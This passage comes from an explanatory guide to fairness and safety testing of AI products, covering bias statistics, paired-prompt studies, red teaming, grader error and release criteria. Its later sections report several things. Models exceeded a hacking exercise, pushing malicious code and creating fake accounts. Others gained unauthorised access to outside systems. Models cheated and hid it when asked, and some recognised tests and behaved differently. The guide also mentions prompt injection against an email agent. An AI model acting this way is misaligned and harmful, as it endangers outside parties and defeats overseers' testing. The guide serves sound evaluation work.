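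The whole interval lies below 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in selection rates. But the interval includes 0.80, so the ratio might not stay below four-fifths with many more applicants of the same kind. At the same selection rates, the employer would need about 3,500 applicants instead of 1,400 to bring the top of the interval below 0.80. The interval also doesn't show why the rates differ. The cause could be bias in the program, a real difference in qualifications, or both.

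The regulations allow for some of this uncertainty. A ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, while a ratio above 0.80 may count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. These exceptions matter because the rule alone makes many mistakes in small samples. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* finds that it misses many cases of real discrimination and often flags procedures that don't discriminate. For example, if every applicant had a 30% chance of being selected, the selection rate for a group of 20 would still fall below four-fifths of the rate for a group of 50 about three times in ten.

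The rule's official status is also uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring. The proposal is under review at the White House. The calculation would still be useful to employers if the guidelines were withdrawn.

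### Why the measures conflict

The three measures are connected by a simple formula:

selection rate = share qualified × true-positive rate ÷ precision

For group A this is 0.50 × 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.30, and for group B it is 0.40 × 0.45 ÷ 0.857 = 0.21. The groups differ partly because 50% of group A is qualified, compared with 40% of group B. Statisticians call these shares base rates.

The clearest fault is that qualified people in group B are less likely to get an interview. If the employer fixes this by raising their true-positive rate to 54%, and precision stays at 86%, the program selects about 86 of the 160 qualified applicants in group B. In all, it selects about 101 people from the group, or 25.2%. The selection-rate ratio rises to 0.84 but stays below 1 because the base rates still differ.

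If the employer also raised precision in group B to 90%, the ratio would fall to 0.80, the ratio of the base rates. Even a program that made no mistakes would select 50% of group A and 40% of group B. To reach a ratio of 1, the employer would have to select 120 people from group B. With the true-positive rate still at 54%, only 72% of those 120 would be qualified. When base rates differ, the three measures can't all be equal across the groups unless the program selects no qualified people.

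Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for programs that give people a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. First, a score should mean the same thing in each group, so that about 30% of the people in each group who score 30% have the predicted outcome. Second, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in each group. Third, the same should be true of people who don't have the outcome. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true.

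The proof helped explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the two sides were using different conditions for fairness, so both sets of figures could be correct.

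*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) contains a version closer to the hiring example. If base rates differ between groups and the classes can't be perfectly separated, a program can't have both equal precision and equal rates of both kinds of error across the groups. Suppose both groups in the audit had a true-positive rate of 54% and a precision of 90%. The program would then wrongly select 6% of unqualified applicants in group A and 4% in group B.

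Testers can still justify their choice of measure by asking what each error does to people, as Roy and colleagues do. For hospital software that decides who gets help after going home, Roy and colleagues give priority to missed cases, because a missed patient may die while a false alarm mainly wastes staff time. For the hiring screener, the most serious harm to applicants is that qualified people lose a chance of a job, so the true-positive rate is a sensible main measure. The employer should still report the selection-rate ratio, because it doesn't depend on judgements of who is qualified. If biased assessors produced the 50% and 40% figures, the true-positive rates and precision would be wrong too.

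A quick way to equalise the rates is to give each group its own cut-off score. In tests on synthetic patient data, Roy and colleagues found that separate cut-offs reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. In hiring, however, a lower cut-off for one group treats applicants differently depending on their group and may be unlawful. It is usually better to find out why the program overlooks qualified people in group B. It may penalise career breaks, for example, or fail to recognise the names of certain colleges.

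### Paired prompts

Many products that generate text or images don't select people, so testers have no selection rates to compare. Instead, they can use pairs of prompts that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. If the outputs differ systematically, that detail is the likely cause. The idea comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers matching applications under different names. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

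In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 real job adverts, they created four pairs of fictitious candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They gave each model 24,024 pairs and asked it to answer yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

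GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, chose candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results would no longer be significant after a strict correction for testing so many models. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations, but their older generation consists of a single model. They also argue that a fair screener wouldn't favour either group.

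The gap in interview rates between groups can greatly understate how much a name matters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Only the candidate with the Black name got an interview in roughly 2,180 of those pairs, and only the candidate with the White name did in roughly 1,460. Because these differences ran in opposite directions, most of them cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 percentage points. Some of the differences may be reactions to particular names rather than to race, but no applicant should lose an interview over either. Testers should report how often the answer changes as well as the gap between groups.

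Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, again changing only the names. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. But candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the data couldn't show for certain that the position effect was larger.

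When asked to rank four applications that were identical except for the name, the models ranked them as tied every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They gave ties just as consistently when only a hobby differed, so the ties aren't evidence of a hidden preference, but they don't show fair treatment either, because real applicants don't have identical applications.

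Vohra and Ravikiran dealt with this by disguising the comparison. They gave the models applications of varying quality and rotated the names, so that each group appeared equally often with strong and weak applications and in each position on the list. Rotation is easy to get wrong. In one of their checks, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White names, but the two groups of names had appeared on different applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

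Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial biases in some of the data to test their method. It reliably found the larger ones but not the smallest. Any team can and should run this check, because a test that can't find a planted bias is no evidence that the product is fair. Even a good result covers only what the team tested. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, and names were the only sign of race or gender.

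### Answers with no single right version

A chatbot can word good advice in hundreds of ways, so a difference between two answers may not indicate bias. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners have trouble defining "fair output" for generative AI because there are so many possible answers and it is often unclear which groups those answers affect.

The result can also depend on which output testers examine. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions each, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five language models, most of them several years old, then estimated a salary for each version, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment.

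The models gave men higher average salaries than women in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter, for instance, estimated $899 more for men. The job recommendations tilted only slightly towards management for men. The written assessments described women with more words about warmth and fewer about agency. A team that tested only the job recommendations would have found little bias and missed the consistent salary gap. Gao and colleagues asked for interview decisions and found that most newer models favoured women.

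The design changed several things at once, a weakness other teams should avoid because it obscures what the model is responding to. The versions differed in descriptions as well as names and pronouns. Men were "decisive", for example, and women "empathetic". Most of the difference in the written assessments followed from these words. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on 300 résumés, giving men and women identical descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

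Testers should also signal group membership in more than one way. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises work by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different signals of the same group membership changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and the choice of signal could reverse the direction of the apparent bias. A test that uses only names may therefore miss bias against people who write in a dialect or state their background directly.

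Bias can also appear in text that someone else will use to make a decision. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write 982,656 summaries of résumés under different names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the sentence evaluating the candidate varied slightly with the name, with larger changes in a small number of cases. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation made the decisions unstable but did not consistently favour any group. An audit that compared only group averages could miss this instability.

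Nghiem and colleagues also ran each request twice with the same name, to measure how much the text varied on its own. This control is essential and takes little work. Suppose the team building the health chatbot sends it 500 descriptions of symptoms and records whether each answer recommends urgent care. If repeating the same prompt changes the recommendation 4% of the time and changing the name changes it 4.5% of the time, the team has little evidence that names matter. If changing the name changes 10% of recommendations, the team has a problem to investigate.

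Before the test, the team should also decide which differences in the chatbot's answers the task justifies. The chatbot may ask a woman with abdominal pain whether she could be pregnant, but it shouldn't recommend urgent care less often for a Black woman than for a White woman with the same symptoms. Clinicians can compare the parts of the answers that a program can't score, preferably with the names hidden so that their expectations don't affect the results.

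### How teams misuse fairness tests

Fairness toolkits are software packages that calculate many fairness measures at once. They save work but also make it easy to run every measure and report only the ones that make a model look fair. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balayn and others in which many practitioners applied all the measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then used selected ones to argue that a model was fair.

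The invented hiring screener's overall accuracy, the share of all applicants it classifies correctly, is 74% for group A and 75% for group B, so the employer could say that it works slightly better for group B. Its precision differs by only 4 points between the groups, which could easily be chance. Yet it rejects 55% of the qualified applicants in group B, compared with 46% in group A. Accuracy is still higher for group B because a larger share of group B's applicants are unqualified, and the program is better at rejecting unqualified applicants than at finding qualified ones.

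Testers should choose the main measure and the pass mark before seeing any results, and report the other measures as well. They should also allow for the number of comparisons they make, because with 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, a perfectly fair product has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

Another common mistake is to delete the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, and declare the problem solved. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, a 2022 study by Deng and colleagues that observed practitioners using the toolkits, reports that participants who regarded sex as sensitive did this. Deleting the attribute leaves its proxies in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a rule can be biased between two groups even without access to anyone's group, because the other information about people differs between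 the groups.

Deleting the attribute also makes the bias harder to find, since testers can't compare groups if they don't know who belongs to which. It is better to keep the attribute out of the model but store it separately, with restricted access, for testing. Where the law or a lack of data prevents this, the team should record that it couldn't do the test.

Finding the proxies is difficult too. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to tell whether a disparity comes from proxies or from faulty labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it failed without warning in all 48 cases that used a trained model. Their data was synthetic, so the rates may not carry over to real hospitals, but a team working with real records can also list the wrong proxies. If it tests only the proxies it has thought of, a clean result doesn't show that the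 others are harmless.

Teams also draw conclusions from groups that are too small to judge. Suppose the employer wants to know how the screener treats women over 50 in group B, and finds 20 of them, 8 of whom are qualified. The true-positive rate is calculated from only those 8. If the program selects 4 of them, the rate is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 84%, so the employer can't tell whether these women do much better or much worse than other applicants.

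*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measures how a bias test's ability to detect a gap improves with subgroup size. With a planted gap of 0.15 between a subgroup and everyone else, the test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. A team testing the group of 5 would therefore wrongly report "no significant bias" about nine times out of ten.

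Testers can work out beforehand how large a disparity a test will be able to detect. The method in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates what share of a group of a given size the system would have to reject before the result counted as evidence of bias. If even a very large disparity wouldn't count, the team knows in advance that passing the test won't show the product is unbiased toward that group.

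*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends recording such groups as unresolved instead of unbiased. The team can then collect more data or combine similar groups, although combining them may hide a problem that affects only one. It can also look at other evidence, such as which information the program uses and how decisions about these people were made. For the 20 women over 50, the employer could read every application and check the reason for each rejection in a day or two.

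## Safety testing of generative products and agents

Safety testing looks for things a product should not do to anyone, such as recommending a dangerous dose or sending an email the user never approved, whereas bias testing compares how the product treats different groups. For each kind of failure, testers want to know whether it can happen and how often it will in ordinary use. Methods that are good at finding failures are often bad at estimating how common they are, so teams need more than one method.

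### How the methods divide the work

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule. The team behind the health chatbot could write 2,000 questions about medicines, run them on every new version and see within hours whether the latest change had made the answers worse. Microsoft has a central platform for this, with benchmarks on subjects including hazardous content, AI companionship and skill at biology research. The questions stay the same, though, while users keep thinking of new ones. A team can also raise the score by tuning the product to the benchmark, without making the product safer elsewhere.

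In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system behave badly, changing their approach when something doesn't work. This lets a team find faults that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which combines human testers with software tools, ran more than 100 operations in 2025. It concentrates on new kinds of products and those that could do the most damage.

Both methods produce far more output than people can read. At one answer a minute, a reviewer would need about 167 hours to read 10,000 answers. Teams therefore use automated grading, in which a program, usually another language model, checks whether each output breaks the rules. Microsoft's open-source framework ASSERT also helps developers turn a written description of acceptable behaviour into tests that a program can run and score.

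Outside experts supply knowledge that the developer lacks. Few software companies employ anyone who can judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help somebody make a weapon. In the past year Microsoft used ten firms with general expertise in AI risk, and eight other firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Outsiders also have less reason to want the product launched, although the company still controls what they can examine and for how long.

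The methods work best together. If a red-teamer finds that the chatbot gives adult doses to parents who mention a child only in passing, the team can write 200 similar questions and add them to the benchmark. An automated grader can then score every later version's answers, and a pharmacist can check a sample of its decisions.

### Why teams test with and without safeguards

Testing a product with its safeguards off shows how much it depends on them. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which are programs that detect and block unauthorised hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this let testers measure what the model attempts when the classifiers aren't there to block it. The result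 matters to anyone who builds on the model with weaker filters, and to the developer if a filter fails.

A test with the safeguards on shows what users will get, including wrongful refusals of harmless requests. The team can't work this out from separate tests of the model and the filter. Suppose the unfiltered chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 5% of hostile prompts, and the filter stopped 98% of dangerous answers when the team tested it alone. Multiplying 5% by the 2% that the filter missed suggests that 0.1% of hostile prompts will succeed. But wording strange enough to draw a dangerous answer from the model may also make that answer strange enough to get past the filter. If the filter stops only 80% of those answers, 1% of hostile prompts will succeed, ten times as many as the team expected.

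### The MAI-Image case

Microsoft's image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 went through most of these tests. The developers were mainly concerned about explicit violence, nudity and child safety. They first removed such material from the training data to make the models less likely to learn to depict it, and then tested the models in stages.

| Stage | What the testers did | What Microsoft reports |
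|---|---|---|
| Raw model | Gave Image-1 hostile prompts with no safeguards on | A limited set of harmful images |
| Filters on | Added programs that screen prompts and finished images | Strong performance, with some unusual cases unsolved |
| Internal adversarial set | Ran the company's own collection of hostile prompts | A small subset that needed closer review, generally mild or ambiguous; the team added more detectors |
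| Public benchmark | Repeated the exercise on a public benchmarking platform | More blocked images; the remaining cases were highly ambiguous |
| Child-safety review | Looked for images that could show children in worrying situations | One minor risk; the team made the filter stricter |
| Manual review | Looked through more than 2,000 images from Image-2 | A very small number of potentially harmful images, all ambiguous |

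The order makes sense because each stage tests the fixes from the one before. Image-2 started with the safeguards the team had developed for Image-1. Microsoft also built a testing platform between the two launches so it would rely less on people trying prompts by hand.

The child-safety review found that a prompt that doesn't mention children, such as "people jumping on a trampoline", may well lead the model to draw some. A list of forbidden words would have missed this problem. The team responded by changing the score at which the filter blocks an image. Microsoft acknowledges that the stricter setting also blocks some harmless images, but considers this acceptable to protect children.

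Microsoft doesn't give the figures needed to work out how many more harmless prompts the new threshold blocks for each extra harmful one it stops. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts seek a harmful image, and at the old threshold the filter catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, about 500 harmless prompts. If it catches 95 at the new threshold and wrongly blocks 2%, about 2,000, it would block 1,500 more harmless prompts to stop five more harmful ones, or 300 for each. That could still be right for sexual imagery of children, but few people would accept it for cartoon violence.

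The 2,000 images are the only count in Microsoft's account. The company doesn't say how many prompts it used at the other stages, what share of them failed, what result would have stopped the launch or how often the filters block harmless requests. "A very small number" out of 2,000 could be 2 images or 20. If people made a million images a day, those rates would produce 1,000 or 10,000 doubtful images daily. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* gives a no more precise aim for a later model, which is to "reduce the generation of harmful or inappropriate" images. Almost any filter would meet that aim.

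Microsoft reports that all sexualised or exploitative content involving children was blocked in the Image-2 review. It also found that doubtful images, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, appeared sporadically, which it took as a sign of random variation rather than a predictable fault. It is useful for engineers to know that there is no single cause to repair, but the finding is less reassuring for a product with millions of users, because random failures will keep happening at roughly the same rate.

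### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how medical researchers use the rule of three when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. The rule estimates the highest likely rate by dividing three by the number of cases. By this rule, 2,000 images with no clearly unsafe ones would show only that the rate is probably below 0.15%, or one image in about 670, and only if the prompts resembled those of real users.

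To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, it needs about 474,000 in total. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a product used 10 million times a day would still fail 100 times a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, the team would need 30 million trials with no failures, equal to three days of the product's traffic.

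Those trials also have to be independent. If the chatbot team asks 3,000 questions 100 times each, its 300,000 answers still cover only 3,000 questions. The chatbot could often give a dangerous answer to a question outside the set, and the test would never show it. The testers must also be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

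The bound doesn't apply to red-team prompts, because testers choose prompts they think will cause trouble instead of sampling at random from what users will type. If 20% of their 500 prompts succeed, the failure rate in ordinary use is probably far lower than 20%. If none succeeds, the team knows only that those testers found nothing in the time they had. It can't conclude that fewer than 3 in 500 future attacks will succeed, since attackers can read about new methods, adapt to each refusal and keep trying for months.

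### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

Few teams can run 30 million trials, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. If testers estimate the probability of a harmful answer for every prompt, they can learn even from prompts that haven't yet caused a failure.

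The forecast uses the ten worst prompts in the test. Jones and colleagues found that the probability of the worst prompt producing a harmful answer rises with the number of prompts, and that the negative logarithm of this probability shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The negative natural logarithm has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

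Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. An underestimate can lead a company to release a product it should have held back.

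The forecasts can be off by a factor of ten, so a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. This makes the method better for deciding where to test further than for certifying that a product is safe. The forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. They assumed that later prompts would come from the same source, but real users change their habits, and some look for weaknesses.

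A different method suits a team that wants to know whether training has stopped a model from making a particular mistake. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the example of code that checks a secret token, which is insecure if its running time leaks information about the secret. In 2,000 runs before training and 2,000 after, they typically saw no failures, so they couldn't tell whether the training had helped. Finding out by counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

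Testers can estimate how often a model makes a rare mistake by reversing the change that training made to its word probabilities, then pushing further in the same direction until the mistake is common enough to count in a small number of runs. They use the mistakes at that point to calculate how fast the rate changes along the way, and extrapolate back to the model that the company will release. In 41 tests, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 for one small model. However, the tester needs full access to the model before and after training, which outside auditors often don't have.

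*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by sampling only from the original model. The method periodically shifts sampling towards half-finished answers that look more likely to end in a failure, and corrects the estimate for this shift.

### When the grader makes mistakes

All these estimates depend on a person or program correctly judging which outputs are harmful. Suppose a product generates 10,000 outputs in a test, and 100 of them (1%) are harmful. An automated grader flags 80% of the harmful outputs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

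| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 278 outputs, but only 80 of them (29%) are harmful. It wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless outputs, but there are 99 times as many of those as harmful ones. A team that relied on the grader's count would report a failure rate of 2.78%, nearly three times the true rate.

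If the team knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the total. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard formula, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the grader flags, here 2%. The corrected rate is (0.0278 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.0078 ÷ 0.78 = 0.01, or 1%, which matches the true rate.

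The team has to estimate the grader's error rates by having people label some of the same outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty of those labels in the final margin of error. In one of its examples, with a weaker grader, about 200 human labels are enough to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough to compare two chatbots' general accuracy, but it is too wide to measure a failure rate of 1%.

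When harms are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can greatly change the corrected failure rate. If people label 500 outputs as harmless and the grader wrongly flags 10 of them, the false-positive rate is 2%, give or take about 1.2 points. The formula gives a negative failure rate if the false-positive rate is 3.2%, and a failure rate of 2.5% if it is 0.8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the grader is not much better than guessing, because the formula's denominator approaches zero.

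Having people check every flagged output is often better. In the example, they would read 278 outputs instead of 10,000 and confirm 80 as harmful. Dividing 80 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimate of 100 harmful outputs, and the team doesn't need to know the false-positive rate. If the team had measured the sensitivity on 100 known harmful outputs, the uncertainty in the estimate would span only about 91 to 111. Those known examples need to resemble the product's own failures, because a grader that detects obvious threats may miss a polite answer that gives the wrong dose.

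When a grader flags no failures, it may have missed them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model grading agents that handled customers' transactions recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. In the main batch of conversations, the model reported a failure rate of 0%, which no formula can correct without separate human checks. Missed failures also increase the number of trials needed under the rule of three. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000, a team needs 300,000 unflagged trials if the grader catches every failure, 375,000 if it catches 80% of them, and 1.5 million if it catches 20%.

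Testers seldom report these errors alongside their published results. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model, in which a deception monitor flagged about 170 of the answers to 100,000 prompts (0.17%). If the monitor wrongly flagged one honest answer in 1,000, about 100 of the 170 flags would be false alarms. Microsoft researchers have found significant gaps in the validity of grading by language models and of common red-teaming metrics.

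### What agents add

An agent takes actions to complete a task, often many in a row, instead of only producing an answer. Suppose the health company lets its chatbot book appointments and order repeat prescriptions. Previously, a mistake about a dose could mislead a patient, who might have noticed it or asked a pharmacist, but now the chatbot can order the wrong dose itself.

Testers have to examine which tools an agent can use and what it has permission to do with them. An agent that can read a patient's calendar may reveal something embarrassing, and if it can also cancel appointments, it may delay treatment. The tests should use the same permissions as the finished product, because a test with read-only access can't show whether the agent would delete something it shouldn't. If the agent has memory, some tests also have to run over several sessions, because an error such as wrongly recording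 that a patient has no allergies may not cause harm until weeks later.

A small error rate per step also becomes a large one over a long task. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of its steps and the mistakes are independent, it will make at least one in about 9.5% of tasks with 100 steps. Some mistakes will be harmless because the agent corrects them, but others will mislead it for the rest of the task. Microsoft's tools for testing agents therefore check individual steps, such as whether the agent chose the right tool, as well as the outcome.

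An agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did. When AISI tested models for cheating, meaning pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, every model attempted it, and the models did not reliably disclose it when asked. Testers should therefore check independent records. For example, they should use the pharmacy's records to see whether a health agent ordered the right medicine.

Agents also read outside material, such as web pages and incoming emails, which may contain instructions meant to hijack them. Microsoft's testers identified this as a main risk for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. The team ran its own tests of whether the agent would resist such instructions, stick to its task and avoid harmful output. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no rates and no baseline for comparison.

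Cowork must also get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original request. That exception needs separate testing because a request can leave it unclear what the user has permitted. For example, someone who asks an agent to "sort out my Thursday" may or may not have agreed to let it cancel a client meeting.

### Testing agents without endangering other people

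An agent test can do damage if the agent reaches the outside world. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

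AISI had chosen those conditions to find out what the model could do if someone misused it. But a test without the product's safeguards needs other protections in their place. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that nobody was monitoring the agents in this incident or in similar ones at other organisations. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

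Anthropic has reported four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) shows how hard it is to find such cases afterwards. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, narrowed them to 9.2 million, had Claude review those, and found no more cases of similar severity.

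AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a setting simulated entirely by language models, including the people and computer systems the agent dealt with, so its actions could not affect real people. The agent carried out unauthorised attacks in the simulation more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Simulation is much safer than testing in a real setting, but it makes the agent more likely to notice that its surroundings are not real.

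### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, which makes the product look safer than it is. It may also behave worse because it believes that nobody can get hurt. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a review of the model's internal workings found that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected its behaviour. The figures for three earlier models were lower, between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

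A model's belief that a situation is unreal doesn't always excuse what it does there. In October 2026, AISI researchers who recreated the July incident in simulation reported that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They also reported that it frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

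Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Users will also benefit if the training was responsible, but they may not if the models only recognised the test.

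Suppose the health agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of the tests it mistakes for real use and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of them, the team will measure a rate of about 1.1%, little more than half the rate patients will experience. Comparing results from recognised and unrecognised tests may not reveal this, because the tests an agent recognises are often more extreme or artificial. A better check is to run the same task twice, once as written and once without the details that show it is a test, such as a patient called Test User or a pharmacy with only one medicine in stock.

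## Deciding on release and watching the product afterwards

A team decides whether to release a product by comparing its test results with release criteria. It should set these criteria before seeing any results, because people with a launch date can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing score.

### Criteria that can stop a launch

Suppose the team behind the health chatbot will launch only if the product gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 randomly chosen medicine questions. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 questions has only a 5% chance of passing. But if the team makes a small change that doesn't help and tests it again with 3,000 new questions, the chatbot has another 5% chance of passing. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 40%.

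Banning retests completely would be too strict, since even a chatbot that fails once in 10,000 questions has a 26% chance of failing a single attempt. A better rule allows a retest only after a documented fix, requires a larger sample, and keeps a record of every attempt.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out release criteria for the company's most capable models. Testers rate how far a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and how much it can do on its own. For cyberattacks, a model gets a medium rating if it partly automates phishing for an unskilled attacker, and a high rating if it gives a fairly unskilled attacker "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive attacks. Microsoft can release models rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. If a model is rated high or critical, the company must add safeguards until a new assessment puts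 it at medium or low, or pause development and deployment.

Two testers could disagree about whether the same results show meaningful uplift. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because the science is young and it wanted flexibility. It has no thresholds yet for two other risks it tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Some companies write a safety standard only when they need it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, did not specify the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities. Those were due in an update before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the company classed its then-unreleased Astra model as critical for cyber operations before making the update. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would add safeguards,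 revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. Slowing training was cautious, but OpenAI would still be writing the standard with the knowledge of which model had to meet it.

A failed criterion doesn't have to end the project. The team has four options:

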